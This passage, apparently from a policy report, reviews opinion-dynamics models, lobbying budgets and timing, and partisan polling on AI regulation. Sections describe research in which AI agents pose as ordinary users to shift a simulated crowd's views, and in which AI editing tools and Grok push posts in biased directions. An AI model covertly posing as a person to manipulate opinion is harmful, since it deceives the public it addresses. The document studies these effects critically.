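The splits depend on the assumption that anyone can meet anyone. Pansanella and colleagues ran the model on a network of Italian Twitter users who had argued about footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020. When every user had the same limit, two opposed sources left most users near the middle. In another version, they estimated each user's limit from the data. The simulation that came closest to the real change in opinion included a source in favour of taking the knee. Such a source could therefore have produced the change, but nobody measured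 whether one did.

### Publicity in bursts

Campaigns often advertise in waves instead of continuously. In *Strategies for an efficient official publicity campaign*, Neirotti (2020) asked how strong periodic publicity must be to persuade a population to adopt an official position. The voters in his model learn from both the official position and one another, and they can settle either in agreement with that position or in a state where they mostly side with their peers against it.

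When the bursts build more slowly than opinions settle, voters move into the opposing state before each burst reaches full strength. The publicity then has to exceed a fixed minimum strength, however large the population. Fast bursts act while opinions are still spread out, so they only need to push the voter nearest the dividing line across it, and that voter then pulls the others over. In a larger population, someone is likely to start closer to the line, so the strength needed falls roughly in inverse proportion to population size.

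That last result depends heavily on Neirotti's assumption that voters are drawn only towards neighbours who agree more with the official position than they do, so nothing pulls the first convert back. Under the mean-field equation above, one convert among a million would make almost no difference. Neirotti's numerical tests, on populations of 5 to 40 voters, confirmed the minimum for slow bursts, but technical difficulties kept him from getting meaningful results for fast ones beyond a rough trend in the predicted direction. He mentions the advertising budgets of the 2016 Brexit referendum as motivation but does not fit the model to that campaign, so "fast" cannot be converted into days or weeks. What a campaign with a limited budget should do is a separate problem.

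### AI tools that edit what people post

The AI editor that acted as an invisible neighbour in the Friedkin–Johnsen model is also an external field, because it pushes many people's posts in the same direction. To measure that push, Tsirtsis and colleagues used other software to score how far each text leaned for or against its topic before and after editing. Google's Gemma 3 model shifted tweets in favour of every topic tested except atheism. A model's stated opinion was a poor predictor of how it would edit, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

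The researchers only simulated the effect on a population. They used the real follower connections of about 80,000 Twitter users but invented the users' starting opinions and their susceptibility, meaning their willingness to change those opinions. When 60% of the users adopted the editing tool, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias of the edits. The simpler, linear version of their model shows how high susceptibility can produce such a large effect. Amplification in that version is always less than susceptibility ÷ (1 − susceptibility), which is 9 when susceptibility is 0.9 but only 1 when it is 0.5. The result therefore depends mostly on the invented susceptibility values.

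Platforms can also change which way messages push opinion. X has a feature that asks the chatbot Grok to explain a post, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's claims supported the first group 35% of the time and the second group more than half the time. They traced the difference to one line in X's published instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

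None of this work tested readers or writers, but Tsirtsis and colleagues cite separate experiments that did. In one, by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, writing with the help of an opinionated model shifted the views participants expressed. Together with the edits, these experiments support the argument's first step, that AI tools can change what people post. Whether the changes then spread through a real network is still untested.

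### AI agents in a simulated crowd

A campaign could also use AI agents that pose as ordinary users in online discussions. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 200 "human-like" agents, language models given profiles based on real Reddit users. In each of four discussions, another 80 AI agents argued for a position that few of the human-like agents held. The table gives the share of human-like agents holding that position after 50 rounds.

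| Topic and position promoted | Without AI agents | With 80 AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| In favour of Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The figures from He and colleagues don't support their suggestion that the AI agents did best where the existing consensus was weak. Their example is capitalism, but without AI agents, 89% of the human-like agents favoured it, the largest majority on any topic. The AI agents had almost no effect on opinion about feminism, where 80% were in favour. Something else about the topics, or about how the language model treats them, must explain the difference.

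The simulation seemed to show a threshold in the number of AI agents needed to shift opinion. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, 40 had some, and 80 and 160 had more. But the number of agents may matter less than how many people see their posts. In a separate test with 50 human-like agents and one AI agent, opposition to abortion rose from 10% when nobody saw the AI agent's posts to 43% when everyone did. An agent that reaches the whole population is an external field as defined above. A platform that promotes such an agent's posts could therefore help a campaign more than dozens of extra accounts would.

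The researchers also removed the 80 agents partway through the abortion discussion. Opposition ended only 1 point higher when the agents were removed after 10 rounds, but 5.5 points higher when they were removed after 30. This resembles the mean-field model, in which a campaign that stops too early has no lasting effect. However, He and colleagues describe the late removal as statistically equivalent to keeping the agents for all 50 rounds, which raised opposition by 12.5 points in their main results. Increases of 5.5 and 12.5 points are hard to reconcile unless results vary widely between runs.

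The profiles came from real people's Reddit histories, but language models generated all the simulated replies and classified which side each one took. The opinion shifts that persisted after the messages stopped may therefore reflect how a model continues a conversation it has just processed. Real Reddit users can return to their earlier opinions after time away from the site or a talk with a friend.

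## Budgets and timing when lobbyists compete

An external field acts on opinions for as long as a simulation runs. In Giachini and colleagues' model, lobbyists instead pay for each message from a limited budget, so the model can be used to study when a campaign should spend and what happens when it has a rival.

### How one message changes a belief

Agents in this model estimate the probability of a harmful event, which for frontier AI might be a catastrophe caused by a model. Each agent weighs two rival beliefs. The optimistic belief puts the probability of harm at 1%, and the pessimistic belief puts it at 99%. If w is the weight an agent gives to the optimistic belief, its own estimate is

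p = 0.01w + 0.99(1 − w).

An undecided agent has w = 0.5, so its estimate is 50%. Every message is either a warning that the harm will happen or a reassurance that it won't. After a warning, the agent's weight changes to

new w = λw + (1 − λ) × (0.01w ÷ p).

After a reassurance, the last bracket becomes 0.99w ÷ (1 − p). These brackets come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The parameter λ measures how much an agent under-reacts to messages. An agent with λ = 0 makes the full Bayesian change, and one with λ = 1 ignores every message.

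Suppose an undecided agent hears a warning. At λ = 0, its weight on the optimistic belief falls to 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01, and its estimate of harm rises from 50% to about 98%. At λ = 0.9, the weight falls only to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.451, and the estimate rises to about 55%.

That calculation leaves out confirmation bias, φ, which also runs from 0 to 1. It makes agents discount unwelcome messages more than welcome ones, by replacing λ in the rule with

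φ × (weight on the belief that the message contradicts) + (1 − φ) × λ.

An agent with w = 0.9 puts the probability of harm at 11%. If φ = 1, its belief moves only a tenth as far as Bayes' rule implies after a warning, but nine-tenths as far after a reassurance. The table shows what three different agents believe after one warning.

| Estimate before the warning | No bias (λ = 0, φ = 0) | Strong under-reaction (λ = 0.9, φ = 0) | Full confirmation bias (φ = 1) |
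|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 91% | 19% | 19% |
| 50% | 98% | 55% | 74% |
| 89% | 99% | 90% | 98% |

Even unbiased agents in the model are not fully rational, because they treat one another's messages as evidence about the event. These messages contain no such evidence, since each agent just repeats its own belief. For example, an agent who thinks harm is 70% likely sends a warning 70% of the time. Giachini and colleagues point out that Bayesian agents who knew that everyone had started at 50% would stay at 50%.

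### What such strong messages imply

Setting the two beliefs at 1% and 99% makes each message very powerful. If they were 40% and 60%, a warning would move an undecided agent with no bias only from 50% to 52%. Giachini and colleagues used 1% and 99% in all their simulations, so the number of rounds their agents take to agree is weak evidence of how long real people would take.

When under-reaction is low, strong messages let the first few speakers decide the outcome. In each round, one randomly chosen agent sends a message to everyone else. The agents' estimates average 50% at the start. If no agent is biased and the first speaker sends a warning, the average rises to about 95%, so the next speaker will almost certainly send a warning too.

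Under-reaction also makes a message's effect easier to reverse. Suppose an undecided agent with λ = 0.9 hears 20 warnings in a row, which raise its estimate to 93%. One reassurance then undoes the last eight warnings, returning the estimate to 85%, its level after the twelfth. At λ = 0, one reassurance would cancel exactly one warning, and the other 19 would keep the estimate at almost 99%.

### One lobbyist with a budget

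The simulations had 500 agents, all connected to one another, so they can't show how network structure affects lobbying. A lobbyist could send 10,000 messages over 100 rounds at a fixed price each, enough to reach 100 agents, or 20% of the population, in every round. Over those rounds, an average agent heard about 20 messages from the lobbyist and about 100 from other agents. Giachini and colleagues ran the model 150 times for each combination of λ and φ, and continued each run until opinions stopped changing.

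Without a lobbyist, the agents usually reached consensus at one of the two extremes, and which one varied from run to run. When confirmation bias was strong, many runs ended in two opposed groups. In one example, 84% of agents settled on an estimate of 1% and the other 16% on 99%. Giachini and colleagues measure such splits by the effective number of groups, which is 1 ÷ (0.84² + 0.16²) = 1.4 here and would be 2 for an even split. Such polarisation was most common when agents both discounted unwelcome messages and changed their minds slowly.

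A single lobbyist who sent only warnings raised the average estimate in every part of the simulation. The lobbyist won almost every run when agents had weak confirmation bias and medium to high under-reaction. Under those conditions, agents' messages to one another partly cancelled out, while the lobbyist's all pushed in the same direction. With low under-reaction, the population sometimes agreed on the opposite view before the lobbyist could stop it. With strong confirmation bias, the lobbyist made polarisation slightly worse by enlarging the smaller group without winning over the rest.

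Giachini and colleagues gave a lobbyist budgets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 messages, which reach between 10% and 80% of agents per round. The range of populations that the lobbyist could dominate grew roughly in proportion to the budget. They write that the lobbyist's influence is complete above 40,000 messages, though that was the largest budget they tested. The lobbyist had no opponent in these runs, so the results don't show what a campaign gains from having a larger budget than a rival.

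### Two equal rivals

When a second lobbyist with the same budget sent reassurances, the average estimate across all runs returned to about 50%, but the two campaigns still had an effect. Where the lobbyists had most influence, the agents' opinions swung back and forth while both were active and settled soon after the money ran out. When Giachini and colleagues let the lobbyists continue for 1,000 or 2,000 rounds at the same rate of spending, those populations took proportionally longer to agree. Where the lobbyists had less influence, the agents usually settled quickly through their own conversations.

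The average can also be 50% when nobody holds that view, for example if half the runs end with everyone at 1% and half with everyone at 99%. A country goes through a dispute only once, so two equally funded campaigns could leave it at either extreme. A legislature might reach a different result if it voted while both campaigns were still spending rather than a month later.

Each lobbyist chose at random from 100 schedules that spread its messages randomly over agents and rounds, and neither could react to the other. Giachini and colleagues justify this with a much smaller game, in which two lobbyists can each send one message to one of two agents. One lobbyist gains if both pick the same agent and the other gains if they pick different agents, so neither can do better than choosing at random. In the full model, with 500 agents and 100 rounds, a lobbyist who watched its rival could probably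 do better than that.

### When frontloading wins

A lobbyist can frontload its budget, spending most of it at the start, or backload it, spending most of it at the end. In a further test with 100 runs per setting, Giachini and colleagues had a lobbyist who sent warnings spend its whole budget in either the first or the last 20 of the 100 rounds, which was enough to reach all 500 agents in each of those rounds. Its rival spread a budget of the same size evenly.

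| Population | Frontloading against even spending | Backloading against even spending |
|---|---|---|
| Low under-reaction or strong confirmation bias | Frontloader wins nearly always | Even spender usually wins |
| High under-reaction and weak confirmation bias | Even spender wins | Backloader wins |

Early messages win in the first kind of population because other agents repeat them. With no bias, the frontloader's first round of warnings raises the average estimate to about 86% before any agent has spoken, even after the rival's reassurances. The first speaker will probably send another warning, and later speakers will do the same. With strong confirmation bias, early converts also discount later replies.

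In the second kind of population, early gains don't last. A frontloader is silent after round 20, while its rival sends each agent about 16 more reassurances, any one of which can undo several warnings. A backloader sends each agent 20 warnings in the final rounds, when the rival's budget allows only four reassurances per agent.

When both lobbyists frontloaded, neither had an advantage. Giachini and colleagues did not test frontloading against backloading, or two backloaders against each other, so we cannot infer from their results what two well-informed rivals would do.

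The small effects of real messages don't establish that AI campaigns should backload their spending. A message usually moves people by a few points, which could mean that λ is near 0.9. But it could also mean that people follow Bayes' rule (λ = 0) and regard each message as weak evidence, as in the example with beliefs of 40% and 60%. Weak evidence accumulates, and one reply cancels only one message, so early spending would then keep more of its value. To tell these cases apart, an experiment would have to send people several messages and then a reply. Giachini and colleagues did not fit the model to any data, and they left out the stage at which officials decide on a policy.

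### Does early persuasion last?

Economists have studied the same choice with contest models, in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning. *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2024) models two candidates with fixed budgets and a known election date. Spending raises a candidate's lead, but each extra dollar spent in the same week adds less. Part of any lead fades each week.

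Diminishing returns encourage a campaign to spread its money out, but fading encourages it to wait. Suppose a campaign has $85,000 for the last four weeks, $1,000 spent in one week moves opinion by 1 point, and doubling the effect always takes four times as much money.

| Spending in the four weeks | Effect on election day if half fades each week | Effect if nothing fades |
|---|---|---|
| $21,250 every week | 8.6 points | 18.4 points |
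| $1,000, $4,000, $16,000, $64,000 | 10.6 points | 15.0 points |
| Everything in the last week | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |

The rising schedule is best when half of each effect fades, and even spending is best when nothing fades. Saving the whole budget for the last week is never best in this example, because the last dollars spent would have very little effect.

A rival changes this pattern less than one might expect. In Acharya and colleagues' main model, both candidates spend the same share of their remaining money each week, so one with three times the budget outspends the other three to one throughout. Neither changes plans when the polls move. But if candidates can keep unspent money for later, both spend less once one is far ahead. Early voting also leads candidates to spend sooner, since an advertisement can't persuade someone who has already voted.

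Consistent with the general prediction, average spending on television advertisements rose as election day approached in competitive American races for the House, the Senate and governorships from 2000 to 2014. Acharya and colleagues used the steepness of the rise to estimate how quickly candidates thought the effects of their spending faded, and the estimates varied greatly between races. These estimates are what candidates would have to believe for the model to explain their spending, and the effects may really fade at a different rate. Late donations would also make spending rise.

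Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2018), in *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, found a reason to spend early. They extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model to a campaign with two phases, in which a person's opinion at the end of the first phase becomes their starting opinion for the second. In the model, people also listen more to the side they already favour. Suppose a voter at 70 on the scale from no new rules to strict rules gives her starting opinion a weight of 0.5 and the two campaigns a total weight of 0.2. Under their formula, the campaign for strict rules gets 0.12 of that 0.2 and its opponent gets 0.08. If the first phase moves her to 90, the split in the second phase is 0.14 to 0.06, so a dollar spent by the campaign for strict rules now has more than twice the effect of a dollar spent by its opponent.

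A campaign should therefore spend more in the first phase when people are more attached to their starting opinions. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* (2018) reaches the same conclusion in a related model. This seems to contradict Acharya and colleagues, but they assume that an early gain fades, while Dhamal and colleagues assume that it becomes the person's own view. The Texas advertisements had little or no effect left after a week, which supports late spending in an election of that kind. Early spending may still be worthwhile on an unfamiliar issue if voters' views become fixed quickly.

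Late spending also requires a campaign to know when the vote will be. That is easy for an election or a ballot measure, but the FRONTIER Act could come to a vote at short notice or never. A group that saved its money for the final week might miss the chance to use it.

### A test with language models

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, tested whether the best timing changes when agents read arguments instead of exchanging numbers. They gave 30 language-model agents different personas and had them rewrite their opinions over 25 rounds. Two AI campaigners argued for and against the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. Each could deliver 250 messages, either early, late or at an even pace.

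For comparison, the researchers replayed the same schedules on a population of numerical agents with bounded confidence. Among those agents, the only stable outcome was for both sides to spend late, meaning neither could gain by changing its schedule alone. Among language-model agents, no pair of schedules was stable. The campaign for the claim gained 7.5 points, converted to a 0-to-100 scale, when it spent early and its opponent spent late, but only 1.5 points when both spent late. It did best when the two schedules differed, while its opponent generally did best when they matched, so one side always had a reason to switch.

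The evidence for this endless chase is fairly weak. Nasim and Fay ran most pairs of schedules only eight times. Across all nine pairs, the advantage of avoiding the opponent's schedule was about 2 points, with an interval that just included zero. They also measured the numerical agents at the end of the campaign but the language-model agents eight quiet rounds later. That delay gives late gains time to fade, which could account for some of the difference between the two kinds of agents.

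A second test, on a claim about the benefits of childhood vaccination, showed a clearer advantage for avoiding the opponent's schedule. But the campaigner assigned to argue against the claim argued for it in 58% of its messages, so the test involved little real opposition. Even without campaigns, the agents drifted towards accepting well-supported claims and rejecting false ones. Anyone simulating a dispute over AI rules this way would need to compare the results with a run without campaigns, and check that each campaigner argues its assigned side. Nasim and Fay say their findings describe artificial populations, not people.

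### Choosing whom to persuade

Competing campaigns must decide whom to spend their budgets on as well as when to spend them. Researchers call the problem of choosing whom in a network to target, while rivals do the same, competitive influence maximisation. In *Competitive Influence Maximization*, Ansari, Dadgar and Hamzeh (2019) first find the most influential people, then decide how much to spend on each while a rival does the same. *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks* (2014) studies the same kind of competition in the voter model, where two campaigns have equal budgets and count their supporters on a fixed date.

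Spending everything on the most influential person can be a mistake when a rival is also spending. In the earlier three-person network, A had half the influence on the final consensus, and B and C had a quarter each. Suppose each person's starting opinion, from 0 to 100, equals the safety campaign's percentage share of the money that both sides spend on them. If the safety and industry campaigns each spend $100 on A, A starts at 50. But if the industry campaign spends everything on A, the safety campaign can put $1 on B, $1 on C and $98 on A. B and C then start at 100 and A at 49, and the consensus is about 75. Spending in proportion to influence, with $50 on A and $25 on each of the others, is safer because a rival with the same budget can at best hold the consensus at 50.

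This example assumes that both campaigns know who influences whom. Political campaigns seldom have this information, and the losses from misjudging A's influence could outweigh the gains from clever allocation.

Overlapping campaigns also waste money. *The price of a vote* (2017) simulates candidates who pay to approach voters one at a time. Once voters decide, they never change their minds. The richer candidate wins more votes but gets fewer per dollar, partly because the candidate spends money on voters the rival has already won.

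The best target can change during a campaign. *Spread, then Target, and Advertise in Waves* (2017) finds that early in a long campaign, the most cost-effective advertising channels are those that reach the most people per dollar. Near the election, reaching likely voters matters more. This is presumably because early messages have time to spread from person to person, while late ones have to persuade the people who see them.

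Campaigns can also compete over which issue voters have in mind. *Voter Priming Campaigns* (Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, 2024) models parties that spend money to make different issues more salient without changing anyone's position on them. When two parties compete for vote share, there is a stable outcome in which each promotes a single issue. An industry group could use the same tactic to draw attention away from AI rules, for example by advertising about jobs or prices.

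### Money in ballot-measure campaigns

Ballot measures offer some of the best evidence on competing campaign budgets because both sides often spend heavily. Researchers long thought that money spent against a measure was more effective than money spent for it. Opponents may need to raise only one serious doubt, while supporters have to defend the whole proposal. Unsure voters can also reject the measure and keep the law they know.

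de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, argue that this pattern is misleading because supporters spend most when their measure would otherwise probably fail. Suppose a supporting campaign always adds 5 points. One measure starts at 60%, needs no campaign and passes. Another starts at 44%, gets an expensive campaign and loses with 49%. Someone who compared only spending and results would conclude that the money was useless, although it worked exactly as intended. The field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to contact, and they found an average effect of about 3 points on ballot measures. That average doesn't show whether opposing a measure is easier than promoting one.

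Some recent results seem to show an advantage for opponents. Ballotpedia reports that in 2024 supporters of ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, raised $76.7 million and opponents raised $4.5 million. Voters still rejected all four state measures to introduce it. They also rejected a measure to repeal it in Alaska but approved one to prohibit it in Missouri, so "no" won five of the six votes. Supporters may have raised so much because they expected close or difficult contests, which is the problem de Figueiredo and colleagues describe.

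Opponents of change can lose even with substantial funding. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the government spent £9.3 million on its campaign to stay, according to Neirotti, while the official Leave campaign could spend up to £7 million of its own, plus some public support. Leave won, but these figures omit the other groups on both sides, so they don't show which side had more money overall.

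In the AI dispute, each side opposes some changes and promotes others. If stopping a law is easier than passing one, industry groups have an advantage when they fight new audit requirements, and safety groups have the same advantage when they fight preemption.

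## Party cues and polarisation

Ballot measures have the advantage of carrying no party label. Campaigns over AI rules could lose that advantage once party leaders take sides. A voter who knows nothing about model audits may still know what her party thinks of them, and she can adopt its view without studying the question. Political scientists call a party's position a party cue when voters use it this way.

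Following a party cue is often sensible. Someone who has agreed with a party about taxes and schools for twenty years can reasonably expect that she would also agree with it about AI audits if she read the bill. The cue is unreliable when the party's leaders know as little as she does, or when they have reasons she doesn't share, such as keeping a donor happy.

### Why cues can divide people faster than arguments

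Suppose Democratic and Republican voters both average 70 on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 100 (strict rules). A good argument for outside testing might move everyone up 2 points, leaving no gap between the parties. Now suppose that Democratic leaders come out for 100 and Republican leaders for 0, without giving any argument, and that voters give their own leaders' position a weight of 0.1. Democrats move to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73, and Republicans to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 63. If the leaders repeat their positions, the averages become 75.7 and 56.7, a gap of 19 points.

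The weight of 0.1 is invented, and the example assumes that each party's leaders agree. Republican leaders disagreed in 2026. President Trump favoured light regulation and wanted to override state AI laws, but Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed him on state laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights", according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). If half of a party's leaders stand at 0 and half at 100, the cue averages 50, and a Republican at 70 moves only to 68.

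### Experiments with party labels

A direct test of party cues would describe the same AI bill to everyone and randomly vary the party named as its supporter. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test for frontier AI rules, although several experiments come close.

Toscano and Stone measured how a candidate's position changes voters' view of the candidate, rather than how a party cue changes their view of the position. Their results still suggest that party cues have limits, since supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among Republican-leaning voters in the most Republican states even though Trump supported it.

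*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, then measured outcomes including support for an immediate halt to powerful AI. This design tests whether people excuse their own party's conduct, not whether they copy its policy. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both what a message said about AI and who delivered it, which separates the effects of the two. However, their messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not the catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act addresses.

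To see the effect of a real party cue, we have to look at a subject other than AI. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on a hypothetical American free-trade agreement and randomly varied the parties' stances. Support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. These people were also more likely to look for more information, so a cue doesn't always replace thought. Trade is an old political issue, and voters may react differently to cues about AI, which they have only recently begun to argue about.

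### Legislators before the parties had positions

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines American state politics between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. It proposes four triggers that make legislators fall back on party loyalty and illustrates them with examples from case studies.

| Trigger | Kept the parties together | Pushed them apart |
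|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Software nobody can inspect | Racial bias |
| Which policy tool they propose | Telling job applicants that AI will assess them | Making companies report applicants' race |
| Who takes part | Academic experts | Insurers against civil-rights groups |
| Which policy area the issue falls into | Government's own use of technology | Insurance regulation |

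A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that assesses defendants' risk before trial. A trade group of bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. The first version required proof that the software was free from bias, and opponents denied that there was any bias to fix. The bill's Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

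In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person.

In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing by a party-line vote. In 2022 it restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. Six academics had testified for it, and only two witnesses had testified against it. Jacobson and colleagues think it also helped that supporters had tied the bill to education as well as policing. They call this tactic subsystem shopping, which means steering a new issue into whichever policy area has the most favourable politics.

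The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and policy tool, so comparing them can't show which trigger mattered. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law. Party conflict may have killed other bills for reasons that don't appear in these four cases.

Their survey has a similar weakness. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. Legislators who already cared about AI may have been more likely to answer, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample against 54% of all legislators. Among respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a party gap would have to be roughly 18 points to be statistically significant.

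Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some questions. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Half of Democrats, but only 18% of Republicans, thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act combines less divisive and more divisive elements. Its publication duties resemble the disclosure rules that both parties accepted, and catastrophic risk is a new problem that isn't closely associated with either party. The power to suspend a company's model is more like the strong government tools that divided legislators in the survey.

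### How far apart the parties are

Most Democrats and most Republicans favour more regulation of AI, but the majority is larger among Democrats. In the first Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 2026, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI.

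The 8-point rise in Republican support between these polls, and the narrowing of the party gap from 24 points to 19, may not reflect a change in opinion. Annenberg asked respondents to judge the government's record, which in 2026 meant judging the Trump administration. Suppose that 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules all year, but one in eight of those didn't want to criticise the administration. About 53% would then answer "too little" in the first poll and 61% would support stricter regulation in the second, without anyone changing their mind. The polls also covered different populations, since Annenberg surveyed adult citizens and Reuters reported on registered voters.

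Majorities in both parties can support regulation without supporting it equally. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a 2025 survey by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation. The researchers describe the parties as being "of one mind" on regulation, and party did not significantly predict support once they accounted for other characteristics. Politicians still face the 12-point gap, however. If support fell by 5 points in both parties, it would drop below half among Republicans but remain at 61% among Democrats.

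Democrats and Republicans sometimes support a specific rule equally. AIPI found that 72% of each party's voters favoured safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. In June 2026, AIPI asked about a "formal review process" run by the government. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. Mentioning the government may have reduced Republican support, though the two polls also differed in other ways.

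People who agree that AI needs rules can still disagree about how to regulate it. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

### What counts as polarisation

Party averages can differ without voters splitting into two camps. In Annenberg's survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". For a random Democrat and a random Republican, the chance that exactly one of them gave that answer is 0.77 × 0.47 + 0.23 × 0.53, or 48%. For two random Republicans, it is 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or 50%. Republicans therefore disagreed with one another slightly more often than with Democrats. If 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans had answered "too little", a random pair from opposite parties would have disagreed 90% of the time.

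Party gaps can also grow without anyone becoming more extreme, through a process political scientists call sorting. For example, half of 100 Democrats and half of 100 Republicans might favour a bill. If 30 Democratic opponents and 30 Republican supporters then change sides, support becomes 80% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans, while total support stays at 50%.

Hostility towards people on the other side is distinct from disagreement with their policy views. Researchers usually measure it by asking respondents to rate the other party's supporters from cold to warm. People can get on well despite large differences over AI rules, or dislike each other despite small ones, so polls about regulation don't measure hostility.

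Annenberg's survey comes closer to measuring party loyalty by asking whether Kamala Harris, the losing Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Annenberg treats this as a relative lack of polarisation, which is fair when comparing issues, but most people in both parties still picked a side on a subject few of them know well.

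### Questions that pollsters repeated

*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) repeats two questions about trust, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) tracks general concern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is the only one of the three to measure support for regulation, but it surveyed local policymakers.

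| Answer | Earlier | Later | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | Rep. 70%, Dem. 54% (2024) | Rep. 61%, Dem. 74% (2026) | Reversed |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | Rep. 60%, Dem. 59% (2024) | Rep. 53%, Dem. 65% (2026) | Grew from 1 to 12 points |
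| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | Rep. 59%, Dem. 46% (2023) | Rep. 50%, Dem. 51% (2025) | Shrank from 13 points to 1 |
| Local officials who support government regulation of AI | Rep. 43%, Dem. 75% (2022) | Rep. 68%, Dem. 84% (2023) | Halved, from 32 to 16 points |

The reversal in the first row probably reflects who was president more than views on AI, because a Democrat held the office in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Anderson and Bishop report a similar pattern in a survey from March 2025. More Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States to regulate AI (54% to 36%), while more Republicans trusted the United States (54% to 33%).

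The growing partisan gap in views of AI companies is better evidence of division, because control of the companies did not change. The Washington Times (2026) reports the same trend in a poll on corporate reputations. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats had turned sharply against them by 2026. Feelings about Trump, who championed the companies, may explain part of the change.

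*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, since updated) provides the most frequent measurements. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI. In the monthly averages, Republican support has exceeded Democratic support since December 2024. This change came a month after Trump's election and a month before he took office, so his policies in government can't have caused it. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. His respondents are paid volunteers from an online research site, and there are only about 330 a month to divide between the parties.

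These series show partisans diverging over who builds AI and who oversees it, but they don't show a similar split in support for rules. On the one repeated question about regulation, partisans moved closer together, but that series ends in 2023, before most of the events that might have divided them.

### Will AI follow climate change?

Jones writes that AI may become politically divisive, as climate science did. In the late 1980s, leading politicians in both American parties spoke of acting on climate change. Their successors took opposing positions, and voters now divide sharply by party. Some of the conditions for a similar split exist with AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had already clarified where each political faction stood.

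Others expect AI's effects to cut across party lines. For example, a Republican parent may want to sue a chatbot company, and a Democratic hospital manager may want fewer rules on medical software. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon agree on little, but Reuters names both among those calling for federal action. Battiston and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

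Uncertainty about AI's effects can strengthen a party cue as well as weaken it. If people can't yet see who will lose from AI, they may take the answer from politicians. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Occupation and party messages might each explain part of that difference. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to stop or delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, and these beliefs already aligned with party preferences. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the alignment is growing.

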